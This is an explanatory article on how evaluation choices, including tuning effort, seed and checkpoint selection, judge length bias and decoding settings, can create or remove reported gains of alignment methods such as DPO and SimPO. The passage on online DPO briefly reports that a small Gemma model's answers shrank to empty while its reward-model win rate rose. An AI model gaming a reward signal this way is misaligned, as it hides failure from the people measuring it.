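# How Evaluation Choices Create or Remove Reported Gains in AI Alignment Methods

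## What a comparison of alignment methods consists of

A large language model trained only to continue text may ramble, ignore the question or give harmful advice. An alignment method is a training procedure meant to make the model's answers fit human preferences or stated rules. Papers that propose a new method nearly always compare it with several older ones on a few benchmarks and include a table in which the new method scores best. The size of its lead depends partly on the method and partly on how the researchers ran the comparison.

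### Preference pairs, DPO and SimPO

Much of this research concerns preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers. A person or another model reads two answers to the same prompt and marks one as better. Each training example then consists of the prompt $x$, the preferred answer $y_w$ ("winning") and the rejected answer $y_l$ ("losing"). Before this stage, the model normally learns to imitate good example answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Papers measure their gains relative to the resulting SFT model.

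The older way to use preferences had two stages. Researchers first trained a separate reward model to predict which answers people like, then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high rewards, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without both stages. The model that best balances reward against drift has a known form: its probability for an answer is proportional to the starting model's probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Solving that equation for $r$ gives $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the two probabilities, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, the chance that one answer beats another depends only on the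 difference between their rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is the loss of direct preference optimization (DPO), the quantity that training pushes down:

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\log \rho(y_w) - \log \rho(y_l)]\big)\Big], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with weights $\theta$, assigns to answer $y$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a frozen copy of the SFT model, and $\rho(y)$ is the ratio of the two models' probabilities for $y$. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all preference pairs, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of the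 preferred answer and halves that of the rejected answer, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626.

DPO became the usual baseline, and a crowd of variants followed. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, needed a taxonomy with four branches to sort them. One of the best known is SimPO, from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*:

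$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_w) - s(y_l)] - \gamma\big)\Big], \qquad s(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

This method drops the reference model and gives each answer a score $s(y)$, its average log-probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word), where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. $\beta$ now only scales the difference between the two scores, so its values in the two methods are not comparable. The new constant $\gamma$ is a target margin that the scaled difference should exceed. The motivation for dropping the reference model is that a model generates answers from its own probabilities alone. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

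### The three benchmarks

Neither loss shows whether the answers got better. To measure that, most papers of this kind use benchmarks of open-ended prompts and have another language model judge the answers. This practice is based largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which found that GPT-4's verdicts agreed with human ones more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other.

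MT-Bench, from the same paper, has 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, math, coding and roleplay. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with A. In the version that alignment papers usually report, the judge (originally GPT-4) grades each answer from 1 to 10 without comparing it to another model's, and the score is the average grade. Zheng and colleagues warned that such grading may miss subtle differences between two models, and that the grades may shift when the judge model changes.

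AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions, chosen to resemble what users typed into an early public chatbot demo. The model under test and a fixed opponent, GPT-4 Turbo, both answer each one. GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge, and it gives a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of those probabilities, as a percentage, so a model identical to the opponent scores 50. Because judges tend to favor long answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) added a length-controlled win rate, a regression estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long.

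Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, which Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, selected from 200,000 that users had typed into Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. A language model scored each prompt on seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for domain knowledge, and the final 500 are mostly technical problems. Version 0.1 compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early GPT-4. The judge, typically GPT-4 Turbo, rates each pair of answers twice on a five-point scale, with the order swapped the second time. A statistical model turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts per model into a win rate. Version 2.0 is a different test. SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, with GPT-4.1 or Gemini 2.5 as judge. For the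 hard prompts, the comparison model is o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

Benchmarks differ in how well they separate models. Li and colleagues took 20 leading models from early 2024 and counted the pairs whose 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. These made up 87.4% of pairs on Arena-Hard, 83.2% on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, and 22.6% on MT-Bench. The models came from different companies and varied widely in ability. Two methods applied to the same small model will usually score closer together, which makes them harder to separate.

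All three date from 2023 and 2024 but are still in use. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, October 2026), which proposes another DPO variant, used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench as its main public benchmarks. It left Arena-Hard out of the main results because OpenAI had retired the GPT-4 Turbo version that judged the earlier papers' answers. (A user's post in the OpenAI forum thread *Deprecation notice* gives the shutdown date as March 26, 2026.) When Qu and colleagues re-scored the models released with the SimPO study using a newer judge, the ranking was very different. The retired model was also the AlpacaEval 2 judge in 2024, so new scores on that benchmark need a substitute judge too.

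### A headline result from 2024

According to the SimPO paper's abstract, the new method beats DPO by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard and up to 6.4 on AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues compared the methods from four starting points, using a Base and an Instruct setup for each of two model families, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the Base setup, they did the supervised fine-tuning themselves on public data, and in the Instruct setup, they used the maker's own chat model. Each figure in the abstract is the largest gain on its benchmark, and the two come from different rows of the results. Each cell below gives DPO's score, then SimPO's, then the gain.

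| Starting point | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw win rate | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench, GPT-4 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 15.1, 21.5 (+6.4) | 12.5, 20.8 (+8.3) | 10.4, 16.6 (+6.2) | 7.3, 7.3 (0) |
| Mistral-Instruct | 26.8, 32.1 (+5.3) | 24.9, 34.8 (+9.9) | 16.3, 21.0 (+4.7) | 7.6, 7.6 (0) |
| Llama-3-Base | 18.2, 22.0 (+3.8) | 15.5, 20.3 (+4.8) | 15.9, 23.4 (+7.5) | 7.7, 7.7 (0) |
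| Llama-3-Instruct | 40.3, 44.7 (+4.4) | 37.9, 40.5 (+2.6) | 32.6, 33.8 (+1.2) | 8.0, 8.0 (0) |

SimPO leads in every row on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, a much more consistent result than many papers report. But its gain on Arena-Hard ranges from 1.2 to 7.5 points depending on the starting model. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, SimPO shows no gain with GPT-4 as judge and a gain of between 0 and 0.3 points with GPT-4 Turbo.

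In an appendix to the same paper, Meng and colleagues added SimPO's averaging over length to DPO. On Mistral-Base this raised DPO from 15.1 to 21.0, almost level with SimPO, but on Mistral-Instruct it lowered DPO from 26.8 to 21.7. They attribute the difference to the preference data, which had a strong length bias for Mistral-Base, with winning and losing answers of unequal length, but not for Mistral-Instruct. So most of the 6.4-point gain, the largest on AlpacaEval 2, seems to come from using length averaging on data with a strong length bias.

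### The same result, step by step

Getting from two loss functions to a figure like 6.4 takes seven steps, and the researcher has to make a choice at each one. The right-hand column shows these steps for the Mistral-Base comparison on AlpacaEval 2.

| Step | What the researcher must choose | What Meng and colleagues chose |
|---|---|---|
| Tune | Which settings to try for each method, and how many | Four learning rates for both methods; three values of β for DPO; two of β and six of γ for SimPO |
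| Train | Starting model, preference data, number of passes, seed | Mistral-7B after their own supervised fine-tuning; one pass over the UltraFeedback dataset in batches of 128 |
| Select a run | Which trained model to report, and by what criterion | The best-performing settings for each method |
| Generate answers | Decoding settings, prompt template, length limit | Random sampling at temperature 0.7 (higher temperatures give more varied text) |
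| Judge | Which judge, with what instructions, seeing the answers in what order | GPT-4 Turbo, comparing two answers at a time |
| Aggregate | The opponent, the averaging rule, any correction for length | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, both raw and length-controlled |
| Test the difference | Which sources of randomness to count | A standard deviation for each win rate: 1.2 points for SimPO, 1.0 for DPO |

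The evaluation protocol is everything between the training methods and the published scores, and a specification is one complete set of choices within it. Seven steps with three defensible options each would give 3⁷, or 2,187, specifications for what a reader would take to be one experiment, of which a paper typically reports a handful.

### How a reported gain can mislead

A difference in scores between two methods may be due to chance, because the prompts are a sample and both training and text generation involve random draws. On Arena-Hard with Llama-3-Instruct, SimPO's 95% interval runs from 32.0 to 35.9 and DPO's from 30.3 to 34.8, so SimPO's 1.2-point lead could easily be noise. Its 7.5-point lead on Llama-3-Base is harder to attribute to noise, because the intervals, 21.6 to 25.4 and 14.1 to 18.1, do not overlap. But the benchmark's software computes even these intervals by resampling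 the verdicts on one trained model, so they don't show how the score would change if the model were trained again with a different seed.

A gain can also be repeatable but hold under only one protocol. Some weeks after the first release, Meng and colleagues rebuilt the Llama-3-Instruct preference data, using a stronger reward model to pick the winning and losing answers. On the new data, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5 on AlpacaEval 2, but their length-controlled rates were 48.2 for DPO and 53.7 for SimPO. The same benchmark run therefore shows no difference on one measure and a 5.5-point gain for SimPO on the other. Both results are correct. They differ because DPO's answers were longer and only the length-controlled rate adjusts for length.

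A score may also track something other than what the paper claims to measure, and length is the classic example. When Dubois and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo to answer the AlpacaEval instructions concisely, then normally, then with as much detail as possible, its raw win rate rose from 22.9% to 50.0% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed the range to 41.9–51.6%. Meng and colleagues used Arena-Hard v0.1 without a length correction. On Mistral-Instruct, SimPO scored 21.0 on that benchmark, while CPO, another DPO variant, scored 22.6 with answers about 50% longer. Meng and colleagues suspected that length had helped CPO. Their headline figure for SimPO also needed the correction. On Mistral-Base, SimPO's AlpacaEval answers were 26% longer than DPO's, and length control cut its gain over DPO from 8.3 points to 6.4.

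These problems need different remedies. Using ten times as many prompts would reduce the effect of chance, but it would not reduce a judge's bias toward long answers, only measure it more precisely.

It is tempting to think that an honest researcher who runs a single analysis has nothing to worry about. The statisticians Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued otherwise. They distinguished four procedures:

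1. The researcher runs the only test there is.
2. The researcher picks one test from many before seeing the data.
3. The researcher runs one test, but would have run a different one had the data come out differently.
4. The researcher runs many tests and reports the best, which is what people usually mean by "fishing".

Researchers accused of fishing reply, truthfully, that they ran one analysis. Gelman and Loken accept that these researchers did not fish, but argue that running one analysis doesn't show that they fixed it in advance. In the psychology papers they examined, they saw no sign that anyone had. In one of their hypothetical examples, researchers study whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a math test when its problems concern health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory, since men might be more ideological, but so would an effect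 only among women, who might be more sensitive to context. Each analysis would look reasonable to the person doing it, and the chance of finding some effect is far higher than the reported statistics imply.

The same thing can happen in an alignment paper without anyone cheating. Meng and colleagues gave MT-Bench little weight because it separates methods poorly, and the figures from Li and colleagues support this. But if MT-Bench had shown a clear gain and Arena-Hard none, a researcher could have written, just as sincerely, that Arena-Hard's technical prompts are a poor match for preference data about general helpfulness. Nobody can know whether Meng and colleagues would have done so, but the argument requires only that a good reason was available for either outcome.

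Gelman and Loken add that such flexibility does little harm when real differences are large and measurement is precise. By that standard, SimPO's 7.5-point gain is less vulnerable to this flexibility than its 1.2-point gain. Rubin (2017), in *An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem*, weighs several remedies, including preregistration, in which researchers commit to their choices beforehand, and sensitivity analysis, in which they report how the result changes with those choices. Multiverse analysis is a systematic form of sensitivity analysis in which researchers run many defensible specifications and report all the results.

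## Tuning the methods and choosing which training runs to report

Before training, a researcher sets several numbers, called hyperparameters, that the model does not learn. In preference optimization the most important are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model's weights, and the constants in the loss, such as β. Tuning means training with several combinations of these numbers and keeping the one that scores best. Researchers who propose a new method have usually worked with it for months and know which values suit it. They have less reason to spend that effort on DPO, and may run it with settings from an earlier paper. If they do, part of the new method's reported gain over DPO comes from the extra tuning.

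A test by Qu and colleagues shows how big that part can be. They trained DPO, two existing variants and their own LSC-DPO from five starting values of β, and scored every model on AlpacaEval 2. The table below shows length-controlled win rates.

| Starting β | DPO | β-DPO | ε-DPO | LSC-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 19.2 | 16.6 | 19.6 | 22.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 19.6 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 | 10.8 | 12.9 | 19.1 |
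| 0.30 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 8.8 | 15.3 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 15.2 |

LSC-DPO leads DPO by 3.5 points at β = 0.01 and by 10.4 points at β = 0.10. To their credit, Qu and colleagues used 0.01 in their main experiments, where DPO does best and their own lead is smallest. Using 0.10 would have roughly tripled the reported gain. β-DPO, which adjusts β during training, scores 2.6 points lower than DPO at 0.01 but 2.1 points higher at 0.10. This is a rank flip, in which a change in the specification alone reverses which of two models scores higher.

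### How the best settings for DPO move

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) mapped these effects for DPO alone. They trained open Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with every combination of three learning rates (1, 2 and 4 millionths) and three values of β (0.01, 0.02 and 0.04). They extended the grid for sizes that seemed to need it, bringing the total to 70 configurations. Each run made one pass over about 259,000 preference pairs.

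They scored the results on eleven benchmarks. Four are chat benchmarks that use a language model as judge: AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and a chess-style Elo rating. The other seven are static tests that software can score without a judge, such as school math problems.

With the 4-billion-parameter model, the best and worst configurations were about 295 Elo points apart, so the best would win about 84.5% of direct comparisons with the worst. DPO's improvement over the SFT model was 176 points. The worst configurations scored below the SFT model, so a bad choice of two numbers can erase DPO's entire improvement. A new method can beat one of these poorly tuned runs and still be no better than the SFT model, which had no preference optimization.

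The table gives the learning rate of the best configuration at each size, in millionths. A star marks a value at the edge of the range tried, so the true optimum may lie outside that range.

| Parameters | Configurations tried | Best on chat benchmarks | Best on static benchmarks | Best on all eleven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 10 | 8* | 4 | 4 |
| 1.7 billion | 10 | 4 | 8* | 8* |
| 4 billion | 18 | 0.4* | 2 | 2 |
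| 8 billion | 15 | 0.4* | 4* | 1 |
| 14 billion | 17 | 0.4 | 4* | 0.4 |

Over all eleven benchmarks, the best learning rate first rises with model size and then falls to a twentieth of its peak. The best β at every size is 0.01, the lowest value tried. At 8 billion parameters, the best learning rate for chat is a tenth of the best rate for the static tests, so a researcher who tunes DPO on math and common-sense questions and then reports AlpacaEval 2 scores may unknowingly handicap DPO.

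Tuning takes fewer resources if researchers skip the benchmarks and keep the configuration with the lowest validation loss, which is the DPO loss on preference pairs held back from training. Mahadik and colleagues found that this works badly. They rated each choice by its regret, on a scale from 0 for the best configuration in the grid to 1 for the worst. Choosing by validation loss gave an average regret of 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.50 on the static ones. With the smallest model, it selected the worst configuration for chat.

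One reason is that β appears inside the loss. In the worked example of the DPO loss, the pair's loss was 0.626 with β = 0.1, but it would be 0.686 with β = 0.01 for the same model. This can't be the whole explanation, because when Mahadik and colleagues compared only runs with the same β, the rank correlation between low loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. In a preliminary search that started from different SFT models, low loss correlated with good static scores (0.67 on average), but only weakly with good chat scores (0.16).

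Copying settings from another model or dataset is risky too. The best of the nine shared configurations for the 1.7-billion-parameter model was almost the worst for the 4-billion-parameter model, with a regret of 0.997. Mahadik and colleagues also ran the nine configurations on UltraFeedback, the preference data used for SimPO's Base results. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best configuration for each dataset was the worst for the other. So a paper that runs DPO with the recommended settings on a new model or dataset may be using some of the worst settings available.

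Each configuration had only one training seed, so chance may have decided the order of configurations with similar scores. Nobody has yet measured how SimPO's scores vary across configurations in this study's setup, so it is unclear whether other methods are easier or harder to tune.

### The same settings or the same search

Some researchers try to be fair by training every method with identical settings. Others search for each method's best settings, spending the same effort on each. Which method performs best can depend on which of these standards is used.

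β shows why, because DPO sums log-probabilities over the whole answer and SimPO averages them. For a 200-token answer, a SimPO β of 2.5 puts a weight of 2.5/200, or 0.0125, on each token's log-probability, which is close to a DPO β of 0.01. If both methods ran at 0.01, SimPO's scores for the two answers would stay almost equal whatever the model learned, and the loss could barely tell a pair it had mastered from one it had not. If both ran at 2.5, a tiny departure from the reference model would satisfy the DPO loss and learning would nearly stop. One shared value handicaps one of the methods, however uniform the setup looks.

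Even a single method needs different settings in different training setups. In the tuning advice published with their code, Meng and colleagues call the learning rate the most critical hyperparameter and warn that a rate of 1e-5 can make the model incoherent or repetitive. Their four released SimPO models used learning rates between 3e-7 and 1e-6 and γ values between 0.3 and 1.6. They also report a suggestion from Meta researchers that a β of about 10 may work better than the 2.0 or 2.5 used in the paper. A later study that copies the paper's search range could therefore under-tune SimPO, just as the SimPO study might have under-tuned DPO.

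Researchers who want to give each method an equal search must also decide what to equalize. DPO has two main hyperparameters and SimPO has three. If the SimPO study covered every combination in its stated ranges, it tried 12 for DPO and 48 for SimPO. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists search ranges with 3 values of β for DPO and 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO. An equal number of training runs is the simpler standard, and a reader can check it. A space with more dimensions does take more trials to cover, but anyone who adopts the method has to run the same search, and extra trials bring extra chances of a lucky score. Papers could also report the best score each method had reached after 5, 10 and 20 trials, which would show how much a method depends on a long search.

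A method can need only a short search and still be sensitive to its settings. ξ-DPO is attractive because it has one threshold, which the researcher computes from the preference data. The threshold is the 95th or 99.9th percentile of a measure of the gap between winning and losing answers, depending on the strength of the reward model used to build the data. On one Llama-3 dataset, the recommended percentile gave a length-controlled win rate of 57.5 and the other gave 19.2. On Mistral the figures were 33.2 and 29.3, and SimPO scored 30.2, so whether ξ-DPO beat SimPO depended on the percentile. Fan and colleagues give reasons for their rule, and small changes within each recommended range lowered the win rate by only about a point. However, they compared percentiles only on AlpacaEval 2, where they also report their main gains. They tested the rule on writing database queries too, where ξ-DPO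 got 69.0% right and SimPO 68.7%, but they report no other percentile for that task.

### One search, counted

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025) were more careful than most with their baselines in *Pre-DPO*. Their method has two rounds. The first trains a model with DPO or SimPO. The second starts again from the SFT model and trains it with DPO, using the first-round model as the reference, or guide.

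They first fixed the learning rate at 6 × 10⁻⁷ and tried seven values of β for DPO, or two values of β and six of γ for SimPO. They then tried each of the two best settings with four other learning rates. The counts for Pre-DPO below assume that its second round used the same search as ordinary DPO.

| Method | First stage | Second stage | Configurations behind the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 15 |
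| SimPO | 2 × 6 = 12 | 2 × 4 = 8 | 20 |
| Pre-DPO with a DPO guide | 7, plus 15 for the guide | 2 × 4 = 8 | 30 |
| Pre-DPO with a SimPO guide | 7, plus 20 for the guide | 2 × 4 = 8 | 35 |

The search is close to equal in each round, but over the whole procedure Pre-DPO gets about twice as many runs as DPO. To check whether longer training explained the gain, Pan and colleagues gave DPO two passes over the data. It scored 11.0 and 35.2 on two Llama models, while Pre-DPO scored 12.5 and 39.3. This check equalizes the training time of the final models but not the number of runs used to find them.

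On the Qwen2.5 Base model, the best β was 0.005 for DPO and 0.2 for Pre-DPO, so a shared β would have made the comparison unfair. But 0.005 was the lowest value tried, and it was the best for DPO on both Base models. SimPO's best β was the higher of its two values on all four models, while Pre-DPO's best values lay well inside their range. If the limited ranges lowered any method's scores, they probably lowered the baselines'. The two-stage search could also miss good combinations, because it ranks the values of β at a single learning rate and the two settings interact. Pan and colleagues don't describe a development set, a separate set of prompts for choosing settings. If they chose settings using AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, the reported scores partly reflect luck in that selection.

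### What picking the best run is worth

It is possible to work out how much luck. Suppose a researcher trains one method k times, changing only the seed, and reports the best run. If the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, the best of them exceeds the mean by $c_k s$ on average, where

$$c_k = k\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx$$

Here $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(x)$ is the probability of a value below x. Any of the k runs can be the best, which gives the factor k, and the other k − 1 must all score lower, which gives the power of $\Phi$. The last three columns show the gain in points for three values of s.

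| Runs (k) | $c_k$ | s = 0.5 | s = 2 | s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 6.2 |

If a method's scores have a standard deviation of 2 points across training runs, the best of five runs will score about 2.3 points above the method's mean on average. So if the new method gets five runs and the baseline gets one, the new method will appear 2.3 points better on average even when the two methods are identical. Reporting the best of five runs for both methods removes this bias only if their standard deviations are equal, because the method whose scores vary more gains more from selection.

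Tuning involves the same kind of luck, since each configuration's score is also one random draw. If all the configurations in a search were equally good and s were again 2, the best of 12 would exceed the mean by about 3.3 points and the best of 48 by about 4.5. The longer search would therefore add about 1.2 points to the reported score without finding a better configuration. Between 15 and 20 configurations, the difference would be only 0.3 points. Real configurations differ in quality, so luck plays a smaller part than this. Retraining the winning configuration with new seeds and reporting only the new runs removes the bias from both tuning and run selection.

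Choosing a checkpoint by its score on the test benchmark is the same error. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and Mahadik and colleagues, for example, scored about eleven per run. A researcher who scored that many on AlpacaEval 2 and reported only the highest score would inflate the result. Checkpoints from one run resemble each other, so the inflation would be smaller than for eleven separate runs, but a reader can't tell by how much.

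*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used a better procedure to test whether DPO improves models trained to describe the internal states of language models. The researchers chose checkpoints on validation data, trained with five seeds, and calculated DPO's gain over the SFT model separately for each seed. On one of their two measures, the gain averaged 0.089 with a standard deviation of 0.010, so choosing which of those seeds to report could not have created the gain.

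### How much runs differ in practice

The spread s varies widely between studies. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), it was 0.3 to 0.5 points over three seeds, while the gains over ordinary DPO were 3.9 to 4.6 points, so picking the best seed could have added little. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) reports a spread of 2.27 points over five seeds for DPO on a math benchmark, though 12 of its 20 variants had identical final losses across all seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), DPO generally made results less sensitive to the seed.

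*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a fine-tuning study, repeated one recipe with new seeds after it had begun comparing recipes. The variation between runs was about twice the sampling error that papers usually quote. The researchers concluded that they had been reporting differences too small for their measurements to resolve.

In online DPO, the model writes new answers during training and a judge labels pairs of them. Labels cost money, so active methods try to choose the most informative pairs. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one active method with picking pairs at random. The active method selects the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs whose two answers differ most in DPO's implied reward. The comparison gave both methods the same number of labels and training steps, and covered 27 combinations of task, model and judge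 with three seeds each.

Random selection had a higher average win rate than active selection in 17 of the 27 comparisons. With Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-5 as judge, models trained with random selection beat the SFT model 54.7% of the time (standard deviation 0.1 points), compared with 49.0% for active selection (0.9 points). Each cycle of selection and training also took about 20 times as long with active selection. Without the random baseline, several of the active results would have looked like successes. On one harmlessness test, a Qwen3 model trained with active selection beat its SFT model 61.5% of the time. Random selection reached 60.9%, and this 0.6-point difference is smaller than the 2 to 3 points by which the runs varied.

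Some spreads are far too large for a normal distribution to describe. On the harmlessness task with a weak reward model as judge, Llama-3.2-3B with random selection had a mean win rate of 73.7% and a standard deviation of 38.7 points. Three runs can produce those figures only if one failed badly, for example if two were near 96% and one was near 29%. Active selection averaged 96.5% with hardly any spread. A paper that reported the best run of each method would show a tie and hide the failure, and one that reported a single run of each could show either a tie or a gap of more than 60 points.

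There is only weak evidence for Oh and colleagues' suggestion that active selection may protect fragile models from such collapses. Accuracy on standard capability tests had a standard deviation above 10 points in six of the 27 settings with random selection and three of the 27 with active selection. If each of these settings had one collapsed run, as seems likely from the figures, then six of 81 runs collapsed with random selection and three of 81 with active selection, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

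Choosing the checkpoint with the highest win rate can also select a model that no longer answers. In one of their training logs, a small Gemma model's answers shrank from about 206 characters to none as it trained against a reward model. By step 500, all 16 sampled answers were empty, but the win rate measured by that reward model had risen from 50% to over 70%.

### A procedure and its cost

A comparison that avoids these problems could run as follows.

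1. Give every method the same number of tuning runs, over ranges that suit its own loss. Count the runs behind any guide or other helper model. If the best value lies at the edge of a range, extend the range and give the other methods the same number of extra runs.
2. Choose settings and checkpoints on a development set of prompts that appear in none of the test benchmarks. Judge the answers to those prompts, since validation loss is a poor substitute, and read some of them.
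3. Before looking at any test score, fix the number of seeds and decide how to treat runs that collapse.
4. Retrain the chosen configuration of each method with new seeds, and check that changing the seed actually changes the result.
5. Score all these runs on the test benchmarks and report every one, along with the number of configurations tried for each method.

The final runs then also supply the data for a standard error.

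Based on the computing time that Mahadik and colleagues report, one run of an 8-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback takes about 19 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip. Comparing two methods, with 15 tuning runs and 5 final runs each, takes 40 runs, or about 750 GPU-hours, which is roughly four days on a machine with eight H100s. On their larger dataset, a run takes about 105 GPU-hours and the same plan takes about 4,200. Scoring adds to these totals. It took 29% of all computing time in their study, though they scored many intermediate checkpoints with two judges.

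A team can save compute by stopping most tuning runs early. After 30% of training, the ranking of configurations had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, weakest for the largest model. A team could therefore train all 15 configurations of each method to that point and finish only the best three. On UltraFeedback this cuts the search from about 560 GPU-hours to 250, at some risk of dropping the configuration that would have finished best. The five final seeds per method add about 190 GPU-hours, but they are the worst runs to cut because they test whether the gain survives retraining. A team without enough compute for both the search and the seeds can reduce the search to 5 tuning runs for every method. If all of those runs are trained to the end, the whole comparison, including the final seeds, takes about 380 GPU-hours.

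## Generating the answers: sampling settings, prompt templates and software

After training, each model answers the benchmark's prompts. At every step, it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The researcher chooses the decoding settings, which determine how a token is selected using those probabilities.

Suppose a model is continuing the phrase "Paris is known for its" and can choose from only four words. The table shows how often it would pick each word under four settings.

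| Next word | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1, top-p 0.9 | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| food | 50% | 68.5% | 52.6% | 100% |
| art | 30% | 24.7% | 31.6% | 0% |
| museums | 15% | 6.2% | 15.8% | 0% |
| deserts | 5% | 0.7% | 0% | 0% |

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word. A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while 0.5 squares the probabilities before rescaling, which favors words that were already likely. Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p, and drops the rest. Here "food" and "art" reach only 80%, so top-p also keeps "museums" but drops "deserts".

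### Why sharpening matters

An alignment method whose only effect was to square these probabilities would make the model behave at temperature 1 exactly as the SFT model does at temperature 0.5. If every word of a 100-word answer had the same probabilities, then at temperature 1 the SFT model would make at least one mistake like "deserts" in 99% of its answers, and the aligned model in 50%. A judge would see a large gain. With greedy decoding, the two models would write identical answers and the gain would be zero. Lowering the SFT model's temperature to 0.5 would also produce the whole improvement without any training.

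Real alignment methods sharpen the distribution of next words, though they also change which words are likeliest. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effective number of next tokens a model chooses from, calculated from the entropy of its output. (In the example, this number is 3.1 before squaring and 2.2 after.) Alignment typically cut the number by a factor of two to five. In one public training pipeline, supervised fine-tuning lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO lowered it further to 2.17.

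Yang and colleagues also tested accuracy on science and math questions. At temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.9, the aligned Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 78.5% and the unaligned Llama-3-70B scored 78.0%. At temperature 1 with no top-p cutoff, the scores were 75.9% and 63.5%. Changing only the decoding settings raised the apparent benefit of alignment from 0.5 points to 12.4. They conclude that decoding settings have little effect on aligned models, typically less than 10%, but the score of the smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell by about a fifth, from 63.0% to 50.5%.

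Much of the sharpening happens during SFT, and two preference-optimization methods usually start from the same SFT model, so the effect on a comparison between them should usually be smaller than 12 points.

### Greedy and sampled scores

Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Good, The Bad, and The Greedy*, compared greedy decoding with plain sampling (temperature 1, no top-p cutoff) on seven benchmarks. They tested GPT-4 Turbo and open chat models from the Llama, Yi, Qwen and Mistral families. Because sampled answers change from run to run, they generated 16 full sets of answers for each chat benchmark and 128 for GSM8K (school math problems) and HumanEval (programming tasks). Each table cell gives the greedy score, then the average sampled score.

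| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 49.6, 50.1 | 80.1, 75.2 | 84.5, 83.8 | 89.6, 84.1 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 26.8, 29.2 | 23.5, 18.4 | 67.6, 64.4 | 58.5, 31.8 |
| Yi-1.5-6B-Chat | 17.5, 18.0 | 13.7, 11.8 | 74.5, 73.1 | 48.2, 35.7 |
| Yi-1.5-9B-Chat | 23.1, 24.1 | 32.8, 27.0 | 82.9, 81.0 | 55.5, 36.4 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 34.9, 35.0 | 42.8, 40.9 | 85.4, 81.7 | 64.6, 49.3 |
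| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 18.2, 19.1 | 23.7, 16.1 | 83.5, 72.0 | 67.7, 48.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 15.4, 13.0 | 12.5, 12.6 | 45.9, 42.0 | 37.8, 25.9 |

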